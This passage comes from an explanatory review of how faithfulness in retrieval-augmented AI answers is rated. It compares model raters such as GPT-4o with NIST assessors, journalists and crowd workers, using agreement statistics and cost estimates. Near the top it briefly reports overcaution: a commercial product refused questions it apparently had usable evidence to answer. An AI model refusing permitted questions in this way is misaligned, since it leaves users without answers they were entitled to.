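False alarms also accumulate in long answers. Mulakkayala and colleagues' system checked about nine claims per answer, with a false alarm rate of 27% per claim, so even a fully faithful answer was likely to contain at least one flagged claim. The system edited 83.5% of the 176 answers in which human annotators found nothing unsupported. When it simply deleted the flagged claims, it removed about a quarter of the text in these answers. The researchers can't rule out that the annotators missed some errors.

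Commercial products also sometimes refuse questions without good reason. Do Rosario and colleagues found that 11% of one product's refusals came with citations, which they interpret as a sign that the product had usable evidence and was too cautious.

### Delay

Checking an answer before showing it makes the user wait. Li and Flanigan measured how long several correction methods took compared with generating an answer from retrieved documents. Their own method took 3.9 times as long, while three earlier ones took 10, 70 and 150 times as long. The slowest checked each sentence separately, with several searches for each one. An answer that normally takes eight seconds would take about half a minute with the fastest method and 20 minutes with the slowest.

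Current models and parallel checks may reduce these delays. Delay matters much less when a developer rates stored answers to measure a system's quality, since no user is waiting. Cost is a smaller problem, at least in Masimov and colleagues' system, where producing and checking an answer cost less than two cents.

### Can a check be both redundant and harmful?

If a check exactly repeated the writer's work, as the redundancy argument assumes, it would approve every answer the system had just written. Both s and f would be zero, and the check would waste time and money without changing accuracy. A checker can lower accuracy only if it sometimes disagrees with the writer, so the two objections, in their strictest forms, can't both be true of the same check.

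They can both be true in a weaker form. A checker may miss most of the writer's errors because it shares the writer's misreadings, and also flag some correct answers by mistake. Suppose it flags 10% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. Its flags then don't help identify which answers are wrong, but a system that acts on them will still change some answers. With the same repair and damage rates as before (r = 0.5 and h = 0.3), the stronger system's accuracy would fall from 95% to 92.4%, and even the weaker system's would fall from 70% to 69.4%.

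Someone can consistently oppose self-rating because it adds little and second-model rating because it lowers accuracy. A model that rates its own answers may approve nearly all of them, which makes the check almost redundant. If the developer instead uses a less capable model from another family, the new rater will disagree more often, and many of its objections may be wrong. But whether it lowers accuracy depends on how often its objections are right, and in Masimov and colleagues' system a weaker checker still produced a small net gain.

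Removing the check from VeriCite made almost no difference to how many answers were correct, but it made the citations considerably worse. A developer who cares only about correct answers could reasonably leave out such a check, but there is good reason to keep it if users need to look up the sources.

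## How closely model ratings match human ratings

A model's ratings are useful only if its verdicts are right often enough. Researchers nearly always check this by comparing the verdicts with human labels. Models seem to match people much more closely on the average scores of whole systems than on single verdicts.

### The TREC 2024 comparison

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors on answers from 45 systems to 36 questions. The questions came from Bing's search logs and called for long answers, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. Each rater saw a sentence and the first passage it cited, then labeled the passage's support for the sentence as full, partial or none. GPT-4o gave its label without an explanation.

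The assessors produced almost 11,000 labels for 36 questions. For 22 of the questions, they worked from scratch and produced 6,742 labels, and GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label first, which raised agreement to 72%. The 56% figure is better evidence because the assessors chose those labels without seeing GPT-4o's.

The paper gives the totals for each label and five of the nine possible combinations, and the other four follow by subtraction. As shares of all pairs, the results were:

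| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessor: full** | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 40.8% |
| **Assessor: partial** | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% | 24.5% |
| **Assessor: none** | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 34.7% |
| **Total** | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 100% |

GPT-4o gave a higher support rating than the assessor for 31% of the pairs and a lower one for 13%. The most common disagreement was over sentences that the assessor rated unsupported and GPT-4o rated partly supported.

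The totals also give the agreement to expect by chance:

0.408 × 0.461 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.347 × 0.180 ≈ 0.34

Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.33. That is low, but ordinary kappa penalises confusing "full" with "partial" as heavily as confusing "full" with "none". Quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, was about 0.51.

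The table also shows how well GPT-4o would filter out unsupported sentences. If the assessors' labels are correct, withholding the sentences GPT-4o labels "no support" would catch only 39% of the sentences without support, with a false alarm rate of 7%. Withholding the sentences it labels "partial" as well would catch 83%, but would also remove a quarter of the fully supported sentences.

### Why the rankings still agreed

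Thakur and colleagues also scored each system with weighted precision and weighted recall, which count full support as 1 and partial support as 0.5. Poor citations lower both scores, while missing ones lower only recall. One entry in the track scored 0.70 for precision and 0.45 for recall, so it must have left many sentences without a citation. The two scores are identical when every sentence has a citation, because the raters judged only the first passage cited.

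Kendall's tau between GPT-4o's ranking of the systems and the assessors' ranking was above 0.79 on both measures. Without ties, a tau of 0.79 means that about nine out of ten pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings.

Rankings can agree this well despite the disagreements over single labels because averaging removes much of the disagreement. GPT-4o's labels average 0.64 and the assessors' average 0.53. If GPT-4o added the same 0.11 to every system's score, the order wouldn't change. The difference on a single label varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.39, which is most of the distance from one grade to the next. But each system received about 150 labels, so if the errors were independent, the standard deviation for a system's average would be only 0.39/√150, or about 0.03.

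Real errors aren't fully independent, because a rater who misunderstands a passage will probably misjudge every sentence that cites it. The calculation still roughly explains why a developer can trust GPT-4o to distinguish a system that scores 0.7 from one that scores 0.5, but not to decide whether to show a particular sentence. Scores for single answers, which rest on only a few labels, differed widely between GPT-4o and the assessors.

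### A second look at the disputed pairs

Some of the disagreements may have been the assessors' mistakes. To check, Thakur and colleagues took 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and an assessor had disagreed, about 15 per question, and had another person label them from scratch. For the questions where the assessors hadn't seen GPT-4o's labels, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, agreed with the assessor 31% of the time, and chose the third label 18% of the time. For the questions where the assessors had seen GPT-4o's labels, this person agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the assessor 37% of the time.

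This result is striking, but it comes from a single person, whose standard may have been closer to GPT-4o's. The new rater judged half of the disputed pairs to be fully supported, whereas the assessors judged 47% of them to have no support. A lenient rater will agree with a lenient model more often, regardless of which ratings are correct.

One of the paper's examples shows that these labels can be debatable. A sentence states that "some partners" took advantage of Swift's naivety, but the quoted part of the passage mentions only one such partner, John Mayer. GPT-4o chose partial support, which the researchers count as an error because they consider full support correct. A stricter reader could defend GPT-4o's label.

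GPT-4o also made clearer mistakes. It treated police and security specialists as the same, overlooked information at the end of long sentences, and rated sentences as partially supported when they shared only a theme with the passage. The assessors' mistakes came mostly from careless reading.

Nobody relabelled the pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors had agreed, and both may have been wrong on some of them. Even if the new rater had confirmed all those labels, GPT-4o would have agreed with the new rater on roughly 78% of all pairs, and the assessors would have done so on 70%. The experiment is good evidence that the assessors' labels are unreliable as an answer key, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o is the better rater.

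### The 2025 results

The following year, the organisers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and the questions became longer and more complicated. Upadhyay and colleagues compared the model's labels with those of NIST's assessors on 17 questions. They again found that the two agreed well on the ranking of systems but less well on individual answers. They call the model a "reliable surrogate" for people when judging whole systems.

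GPT-OSS and the assessors still agreed closely on how to rank the best systems. Among the ten that the assessors scored highest for weighted recall, GPT-OSS put 41 of the 45 pairs in the same order as the assessors did (a tau of 0.82). Agreement was much weaker at the top of the ranking in the TREC relevance judgements that Clarke and Dietz examined. Raters can agree that an answer is faithful even when it isn't very useful. The system that both GPT-OSS and the assessors ranked first scored lowest of the 20 systems that the assessors rated for covering the question's key points.

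GPT-OSS's labels also gave systems higher scores than the assessors' labels did, and the gap varied a good deal between systems. The best system's recall rose from 0.84 with the assessors' labels to 0.95 with the model's. Another system's rose from 0.48 to 0.79, which moved it from 17th place to 6th. An error like this matters a great deal to a developer choosing between that system and one other, but a high tau for the whole list can hide it.

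### Harder examples

How closely models match people also depends on how difficult the examples are. Tamber and colleagues tested several raters on summaries that people had already checked for unfaithful statements. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unfaithful summaries a rater flags and the share of faithful ones it passes, so random guessing scores 50%. With the same instructions, GPT-4o scored 85.1% on a collection called RAGTruth and 62.5% on another called FaithBench.

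FaithBench is hard by design. It uses 75 articles whose summaries had divided existing automatic raters, and people annotated ten summaries of each. GPT-4o was one of those raters, which probably lowers its score. But OpenAI's o3-mini, which wasn't used to select the articles, reached only 68.8% with the best of three plain instructions. FaithBench scores therefore show how well raters handle difficult cases, but are a poor guide to average performance.

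To improve on plain instructions, the researchers developed FaithJudge, which gives the model other summaries of the same article before it rates one. These summaries come with the passages that people marked as unfaithful, a label for each passage, and references to the source text. On FaithBench's clear cases, this raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy to 84.0%. The model flagged 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones (13%).

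In a broader test, the researchers also counted borderline FaithBench summaries as unfaithful, and added answers to questions and descriptions of businesses from RAGTruth. FaithJudge did better than a plain instruction on every task:

| Task (balanced accuracy of o3-mini) | Plain instruction | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, business descriptions | 75.1% | 85.1% |
| RAGTruth, answers to questions | 81.6% | 85.4% |
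| RAGTruth, summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| FaithBench, summaries | 65.2% | 77.6% |

FaithJudge was also more accurate than HHEM, the small detector behind an older leaderboard, at ranking the ten models that wrote the FaithBench summaries. FaithJudge ordered six of the 45 pairs of models differently from the human annotations, for a tau of about 0.73, while HHEM ordered 16 differently, for a tau of about 0.29. Several of the researchers work or used to work for Vectara, which makes HHEM and sells RAG software, so the company has an interest in promoting its leaderboards. However, the paper openly reports HHEM's weaknesses.

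FaithJudge has two limitations for rating RAG answers. It requires human annotations of other answers based on the same source, so it suits a fixed test set but not new questions from users. It also flagged only 34 of the 84 summaries that annotators had called "benign", meaning that they added information that was true but absent from the article. All 84 are unfaithful by the definition used here.

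### Newer raters

Most of these results involve models from 2024 and early 2025. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested several much newer ones. Nine open models turned short lists of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Four of the researchers scored a sample of the sentences for faithfulness from 1 to 5, and model raters scored the same sample. The researchers refined the model raters' instructions on 540 of these sentences and used another 108 only for testing.

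| Rater | Weighted kappa, 540 sentences | Weighted kappa, 108 test sentences | Same score, test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.74 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.56 | 0.35 | 48% |

The best of these raters matched human ratings much more closely than GPT-4o did in 2024, when the quadratic-weighted kappa was about 0.51. Better models are probably part of the reason, but the task was also easier. The source was a list of one to nine facts instead of a web page, and the raters' instructions followed the researchers' guidelines. Each sentence had only one human label, and none of the annotators spoke Upper Sorbian, although they could follow it through Czech and Slovak.

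DeepSeek's score dropped from 0.56 to 0.35. The 0.56 was too high because the researchers had refined the instructions by trying them on DeepSeek with the same 540 sentences. A developer who adjusts a rater until it matches a set of human labels needs a fresh set to measure how good it is.

The study also found a problem that overall agreement doesn't reveal. To test whether models are less faithful to data that contradict what they have learned, the researchers used some lists containing false facts, such as a date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, which took place in 1620. Kimi K3 rated sentences based on false facts 0.05 points less faithful than those based on true ones, while DeepSeek rated them 0.18 points less faithful.

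On the sentences that people had also scored, Kimi K3 gave higher ratings than people did, by 0.35 points when the facts were true and by 0.16 when they were false. The 0.19-point difference between these gaps is several times larger than the effect measured with Kimi K3's ratings. Its cause is unclear, because neither Kimi K3 nor the people could reliably tell which facts were false. But if a rater is more lenient in one of the two conditions being compared, the comparison can be wrong even when the rater agrees well with people overall.

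### Matching people on correctness

Models can match human ratings very closely when given a correct answer to compare with. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with three trained annotators. The models and annotators scored 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right by checking them against reference answers. The average kappa was 0.80 between two annotators and 0.81 between the best models and the annotators. Allowing for a margin, the researchers classed 27 of the 54 models as agreeing with people at least as well as a typical annotator does.

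Some less capable models matched human ratings more closely than the most capable ones. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 0.81, while GPT-4o scored 0.73 and a version of GPT-5 scored 0.72. The researchers work for NVIDIA, which had several of its own models in the test, but none ranked first. The highest-scoring rater, Mixtral 8x22B, had written some of the answers, though having a reference answer to compare them with left it little room to favour its own.

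These results are about correctness, so they don't show that the same models would match people as closely on faithfulness. A faithfulness rater has to find the relevant part of a passage and decide what follows from it, which is harder than comparing two short answers.

Han and colleagues also explain why correlation is a poor measure of agreement. In their illustration, a rater that always scores answers about 0.3 points too low can have a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings and a kappa of only 0.45. Kendall's tau has the same weakness. A developer therefore can't tell from a strong correlation with human judgement whether a rater's scores are too high or too low.

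### How much model raters agree with each other

Models can disagree often enough that the choice of rater matters, as Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) show in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about medicine, economics and general knowledge and collected 11,943 claims for which it had cited a YouTube video. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 then checked each claim against the video's transcript, title and description.

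Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.2 gave the same verdict on 87.7% of the claims. But depending on the subject, Gemini and Grok rated 3.7% to 6.5% of the claims as unsupported, and GPT-5.2 rated 12.2% to 18.7% as unsupported. GPT-5.2 mostly flagged claims as overstated, while the other two mostly flagged details as missing from the source. The disagreement is largely about how much exaggeration a faithful claim may contain, so a clearer rule might reduce it.

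Two people labelled about 100 claims each, and every rater agreed with them fairly well:

| Agreement with | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Annotator 2 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 each agreed with annotator 2 about 95% of the time, yet the shares of claims they flagged differed by a factor of two or three. This is probably because Gemini had flagged half of the claims in each sample, compared with about one in 20 in the full set. GPT-5.2 flagged five of the 55 claims that annotator 2 considered supported, a false alarm rate of 9%. If that rate applied to the full set, where perhaps 95% of claims are supported, GPT-5.2 would wrongly flag nearly 9% of all claims, which is more than the share that is actually unsupported.

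The samples also leave a lot of doubt about Gemini's lower figures. Annotator 2 checked 50 or so claims Gemini had accepted and found no errors, but in a sample this small, the true error rate among accepted claims could still be almost 6%. The share of unsupported claims would then be about twice Gemini's figure.

A more recent comparison found weak agreement between two leading models. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) tested hundreds of RAG designs, using GPT-5.1 to write the answers and to score their faithfulness with Ragas. As a check, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 220 of the answers with the same instructions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.44 and a kappa of 0.35, which is about the same as the kappa between GPT-4o and the NIST assessors.

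When the researchers used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the faithfulness scores changed but the ranking of their four main designs did not. They therefore base their main conclusions on rankings and treat exact scores as approximate. This is sensible, but four designs form only six pairs, so an unchanged ranking is weaker evidence than it would be with the 45 systems at TREC.

In other tests, models agreed with each other more than with people. Thakur and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B label the 537 disputed pairs too. For the questions that assessors had labelled from scratch, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. The negative figure partly reflects the choice of pairs, since a rater that agrees with GPT-4o on a disputed pair can't also agree with the assessor. Still, both models strongly tended to choose partial support, giving that label to about half of the pairs.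 Two models may therefore agree only because they share the same labelling tendencies.

### When nearly every answer is good

Kappa can also fall simply because the systems being rated have improved. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 150 questions, most of them about recovery from surgery. Three clinical experts rated the answers without knowing which version had written them. Overall accuracy was 68% for the plain model and 97.3% for the best version, which combined RAG with extra training.

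If two raters each mislabel 3% of the answers, independently of each other, they will agree on 94% of the answers from either version. But kappa is 0.87 for the plain model and only 0.44 for the best version. When almost every answer is good, two raters who approved nearly everything without reading it would also agree most of the time, so the same rate of agreement gives a lower kappa.

The scores that Kochelka and colleagues collected show the same effect. For English sentences, most of which were faithful, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek gave the same score 87.7% of the time, but their weighted kappa was 0.47. For Upper Sorbian, where quality varied much more, they gave the same score 77.4% of the time, but their kappa was 0.71. In the audit of video citations, Gemini and GPT-5.2 agreed on at least 87.7% of the claims, but the shares of claims they flagged imply a kappa of roughly 0.3 to 0.45.

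A low kappa for a good system therefore does not by itself show that raters have become less reliable. But it can reflect a real difficulty, since the few errors that remain in a strong system may be subtle enough that careful raters disagree about them. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by measuring the share of unfaithful claims that raters catch. That share will stay the same if the raters are as good as before, and fall if the errors have become harder to see. Measuring it requires a sample with enough unfaithful claims, which for a very good system means labelling many answers or deliberately selecting doubtful ones.

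Kappa was low in the 2024 TREC study because GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed about many of the sentences, not because the scores were bunched together. The assessors' labels were well spread across the three grades, and chance agreement was only 34%.

Disagreement among raters also makes it harder to compare good systems. When Prabha and colleagues looked only at the questions on which the experts' ratings were unanimous, the differences between the three improved versions were less clear. Those versions had accuracies between 91.3% and 97.3%, so a few disputed ratings could easily change their order.

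### When the human labels are wrong

All these comparisons use human labels as the answer key, and some of those labels are wrong. Suppose that people are right about a share h of the claims and a model about a share m, that each verdict is simply yes or no, and that their errors are independent. They will agree on

hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)

of the claims. If people are right 90% of the time, even a perfect model will agree with them on only 90%. A model that is right 95% of the time will agree with them on 86%. But agreement would also be 86% if people were right 95% of the time and the model 90%. The agreement rate alone can't show which of them is the better rater.

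The formula also shows how a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other, as the best models did in *Judge's Verdict*. Two people who are each right about 90% of the claims will agree on 82% of them if their errors are independent, while a perfect model will agree with each person on 90%. Han and colleagues call such models "super-consistent" but point out that they might instead be ignoring subtleties that lead people to disagree for good reasons, and their data don't show which explanation is right.

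Errors that models and people share make the models look more accurate than they are. A model that makes exactly the same mistakes as the annotators will agree with them completely and still be wrong on every claim they got wrong. Training a rater on human labels, or showing it examples of them, could encourage such shared errors. Some of FaithJudge's improvement may have come from learning the annotators' standards, including their mistakes, rather than from reading the articles more accurately. Tamber and colleagues mention noticing some wrong annotations in FaithBench.

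Researchers who plant errors, as Selvam and Ghosh did, know which claims are wrong and don't have to rely on human labels. But planted errors may be easier to find than the ones models make. For real errors, the best available method is to have several careful people relabel a sample without seeing the earlier ratings. The sample should include pairs on which the model and the first human rater agreed, because any mistakes they share will be among those pairs.

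## What human-only judgement offers and how reliable it is

The case for human-only judgement rests on the claims that people are independent of the system they measure, know what an answer is for, can look beyond the retrieved passages, and can be held accountable for their decisions. Each claim is partly true, and the case doesn't require people to be free of mistakes.

### The case for human raters

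Independence is probably the best of these reasons for using human raters. People didn't learn to read from a model's training data, so they should misread different sentences than a model does. Clarke's team also built an automatic assessor into a system to raise its scores. A developer can't easily do that with human raters, because people are too slow to read every draft.

People who are independent of the model may still have an interest in the result, and they may use a language model without admitting it. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, paid online workers to write answers from retrieved passages. They banned language models and saved each text every 300 milliseconds so that they could replay the writing. In a pilot, this exposed several cases of model use.

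People may also understand why someone is asking a question, although hired raters seldom do. Gienapp and colleagues had other workers compare finished answers but didn't ask them about clarity, because it depends on what the user needs, which the TREC questions don't describe.

A human rater who looks beyond the passages can notice that a source is outdated, satirical or one-sided, though models with a search tool can do some of this too. Outside knowledge can also spoil a faithfulness rating. Someone who knows that the library charges ten cents a page may rate that claim as faithful without noticing that the passage never mentions a price.

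Human raters can be held responsible because they can explain and defend a verdict, and can lose their jobs over it. This matters most where a wrong answer could injure someone. But an anonymous worker who earns a few cents per verdict bears little responsibility, and the company that publishes the answers remains responsible for them whoever rates them. In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Laura Dietz says the goal of involving people is accountable oversight, but warns that the wrong arrangement produces only "expensive theater".

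### How to organise human rating

Raters need a written definition of support, with rules for hedges and small inferences and examples of supported and unsupported claims for each rule. A practice round shows where raters read the rules differently. They should then judge one claim at a time while seeing the question, the whole answer and all the passages. They should also have an "unclear" option for claims that make no sense alone.

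Human raters shouldn't know which system wrote an answer or which result the developer hopes for. They also shouldn't see a model's verdict before giving their own, since it may influence them.

Having several people rate each claim reduces random mistakes. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. The gain is smaller in practice, because a confusing passage tends to mislead several people at once. When raters disagree, they can discuss the claim or a more experienced person can decide. The developer should keep the original labels, because the final ones don't show how often people disagreed.

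Even with this care, raters get little help with the task itself. Dietz points out that two people grading independently may interpret the same rules differently or overlook relevant information, and that many lose interest because the work is tedious. She counts NIST's well-paid assessors among the few exceptions, but they also made mistakes in the TREC study by reading carelessly.

### The broadcasters' study

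The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, led one of the largest recent exercises in human rating. In it, 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged AI assistants' answers to questions about the news (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

The organisers chose 30 questions from real audience searches, such as how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. In May and June 2025, each broadcaster put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in its own language, and asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible. This produced 2,709 usable answers. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer. They rated the answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions that weren't in the source. They marked each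 of these as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, or chose "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

The journalists received written and video instructions with examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues. They had to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant produced it. Project teams then checked whether every significant issue was supported by evidence and correctly classified, and consulted the original journalist where necessary.

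The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The accuracy and context figures below come from the report's raw counts, and the accuracy row leaves out a separate question about quotations.

| Answers with a significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 30% | 76% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 15% | 72% |
| Factual accuracy | 20% | 18% | 16% | 14% |
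| Context | 10% | 23% | 10% | 13% |

Gemini had the fewest significant problems with factual accuracy and by far the most with sourcing, so the journalists distinguished correctness from support. The sourcing figure includes answers that gave no direct source, so it doesn't measure unfaithfulness alone. Gemini also accounts for more than half of the significant sourcing issues. Without it, the overall rate would fall from 31% to 18%.

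Some of the journalists' comments show what a knowledgeable person can add. Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a Radio France segment as if it were news. The Radio France journalist recognised it as satire, which a rater who saw only the words of the segment might have missed. In another answer, Gemini relied on Russian government sites for the length of Vladimir Putin's presidency. A Belgian journalist objected that these sites leave out the constitutional changes that allowed Putin to stay in office.

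The study is less informative about how reliable the journalists were. Its description of the methods does not include how often two journalists agreed on the same answer. The later checks focused on issues already reported, so they could remove false alarms but would seldom find missed errors. The journalists also worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants use, and the EBU cites the results in its call for publishers to have more control over that use. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favouritism between them, but not general strictness towards AI. Mixing in answers written by people would have helped to measure that strictness.

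The comparison between assistants is therefore more trustworthy than the 45%. Each broadcaster rated all four, so a strict newsroom would have lowered all of their scores. But the comparison went out of date quickly. By the time the report appeared in October 2025, ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and newer models have since replaced both.

### Crowd workers

Most developers can't recruit 271 journalists, but they can hire people through an online platform. Gienapp and colleagues tested how well this works for judging RAG answers. They took 65 questions from TREC 2024, each with three answers written by people and three by GPT-4o, and had 420 workers compare the answers in pairs. Five workers judged each pair on seven criteria, such as which answer covers more aspects of the topic and which is better overall. This produced 47,320 judgements.

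The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with any number of raters. Alpha averaged 0.19, not far above chance. They then used software to estimate each worker's competence and removed roughly the lowest quarter, which raised alpha to 0.41. Leaving out the 20% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart raised it to 0.48. They conclude that crowd judgements are reliable once a study controls for incompetent workers.

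That conclusion is somewhat generous. The software estimates competence from how well a worker's choices fit everyone else's, so removing the lowest scorers would raise agreement even if they had been the careful ones. As a further check, three of the researchers judged 30 of the hardest pairs themselves, and their alpha was only 0.03. This suggests that some pairs have no clear winner, but it can't show that the crowd was right about the rest.

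Agreement also depended heavily on the format. When workers rated single answers on a four-point scale instead of comparing two, alpha was only 0.21, even after the researchers had removed the least competent workers. This is discouraging for faithfulness, which raters usually judge one answer at a time. But agreement on faithfulness could well be higher, because a yes-or-no question about one claim and one passage is more precise than a scale from "very basic" to "very detailed".

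The study didn't test faithfulness directly. The researchers left out consistency with the sources and factual correctness because judging either requires comparing the answer with its sources in depth. Their workers never had to open a passage. The results therefore show that a crowd can give usable opinions about coverage and style, but not that it can tell whether an answer is faithful.

### One verdict for a whole answer

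Many human-labelled datasets contain only one verdict per text. Under the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that people often approve a summary when the source supports most of its sentences.

If a supported sentence scores 1 and an unsupported one scores 0, a summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported one has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. A strict rater follows the minimum and rejects the summary, while a lenient one may judge by something closer to the mean and approve it. The researchers had five open models judge every sentence in four collections, then tested whether the existing labels correlated better with the minimum or the mean. They also looked for summaries labelled "faithful" in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence, and reviewed some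 of the flagged sentences by hand.

| Collection | Models for which the mean fitted better | "Faithful" summaries that all five models flagged | Flagged sentences that were unfaithful on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Model errors could produce the same pattern, because a single false flag changes the minimum completely but the mean only a little. If a model wrongly rejects 10% of supported sentences, a fully faithful summary of eight sentences has a 57% chance of at least one false flag. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how high a model's error rate could be before the test stopped working. They labelled 492 sentences by hand, and every model's estimated error rate was below that limit.

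The two collections with the clearest results have other weaknesses. In HaluEval, the "faithful" summaries are the reference summaries that came with the news articles, and a language model generated the unfaithful ones. The labels therefore reflect how each summary was produced, not an annotator's judgement after reading it. In AggreFact-Other, more than half of the sentences in the hand-labelled sample were fragments or otherwise impossible to judge. The researchers did the reviewing themselves, and in the second review they knew that all five models had flagged every sentence they were labelling.

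A further test avoids some of these problems. It used two collections in which people had labelled single sentences, about 10,000 in all. A model split each sentence into roughly five claims, and the five rater models checked every claim. The mean fitted the human labels better in all ten comparisons. All five rater models flagged at least one claim in 13.9% of the sentences people had approved in one collection and 9.8% in the other.

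The evidence shows that people approve texts containing unsupported statements, although it doesn't establish how often. A developer can reduce the problem by asking people to judge each claim separately and calculating the overall rating from those judgements. Mistaken approvals can also distort tests of model raters, because a lenient model may match people's whole-answer labels better than a strict model that follows the definition of faithfulness.

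The broadcasters asked for one sourcing rating per answer, so their journalists may have overlooked isolated unsupported claims too. They could at least record a small problem as "some issues" without failing the whole answer.

### Criteria that change during grading

People may also change their standard as they work. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine people use a tool for building automatic checks of a model's output. Most worked on the same task, in which a model extracted names from 100 tweets. The participants decided what counted as a good result, graded some outputs, and then looked at whether the automatic checks agreed with them.

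Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. This is the same shift from "all" to "most" that Zhang and colleagues suspect in faithfulness labels. One of the two also mentioned twice giving a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

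The researchers call this "criteria drift". They describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to discover their criteria. The study was small, and its participants could choose their own standards, whereas a faithfulness rater is given a definition. But raters can still drift wherever the definition's rules are incomplete. For example, a rater may reject the first few small inferences, then accept similar ones after seeing how common they are.

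In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), even specialists who had written criteria from their own knowledge revised them after reading outputs, often adding points about formatting and readability. The researchers ask how much of this revision is real learning and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people saw. A rater who learns that a rule misses an important kind of error should change it, but one who relaxes a rule because the system often breaks it will make the system look better than it is.

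Some newer tools are designed for people to discover their criteria as they grade. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes one that helps users derive scoring rules from the outputs. For faithfulness, a simpler precaution is to let the rules change during a practice round, write down each decision, and finalize the rules before the real grading begins. If the rules still have to change later, someone should regrade the earlier claims.

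### Where human errors come from

Long sources make claims harder to check, especially claims that have no support. A rater can approve a claim after finding one sentence that supports it, but has to read everything before rejecting it, because support could be on the last page. A Swiss journalist in the broadcasters' study faced this problem when ChatGPT gave detailed figures for China's exports, many of which appeared in neither cited source.

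Gienapp and colleagues' writing experiment suggests people make limited use of long lists of passages. The workers had 20 passages for each answer but cited an average of 6.3, while GPT-4o cited 9.2. Both tended to choose passages near the top. Writers have good reasons to leave material out, so this doesn't prove they hadn't read it. But a rater who pays less attention to passages further down may miss the notice about the library's summer closure.

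Tired or hurried raters read carelessly. Zhang and colleagues think people approve summaries on a general impression when checking every sentence becomes too demanding, though they didn't measure how demanding the task was. Payment per task gives workers another reason to hurry. Gienapp and colleagues rejected any questionnaire finished in under ten minutes, a minimum average of just 20 seconds per text. Paying by the hour and shortening sessions would probably help.

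Prior knowledge is a more subtle cause, because the rater may be right about the world. In the writing experiment, workers had to write from the passages, but for about a third of the answers they reported relying on their own knowledge at least a little, which suggests that it is hard to put aside. A rater who knows the subject well may fill gaps in a passage without noticing. Asking raters for the exact words that support each claim should make this less likely, but it also makes the work slower and more expensive.

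### What 10,000 answers would cost

The estimates below are for a developer who wants people to check 10,000 answers with ten claims each, or 100,000 claims in total. They use the wage that Gienapp and colleagues paid, about $13.20 an hour, and add 50% for pilot studies, platform fees and tax. In that study, these extra costs added 48% to the wages for the main study.

The figure of one minute per claim is an assumption that seems reasonable for a short passage. Gienapp's workers needed only about 14 seconds per judgement, but they didn't have to consult any sources. For specialists, such as nurses checking medical answers, the assumptions in the table are two minutes per claim and $60 an hour.

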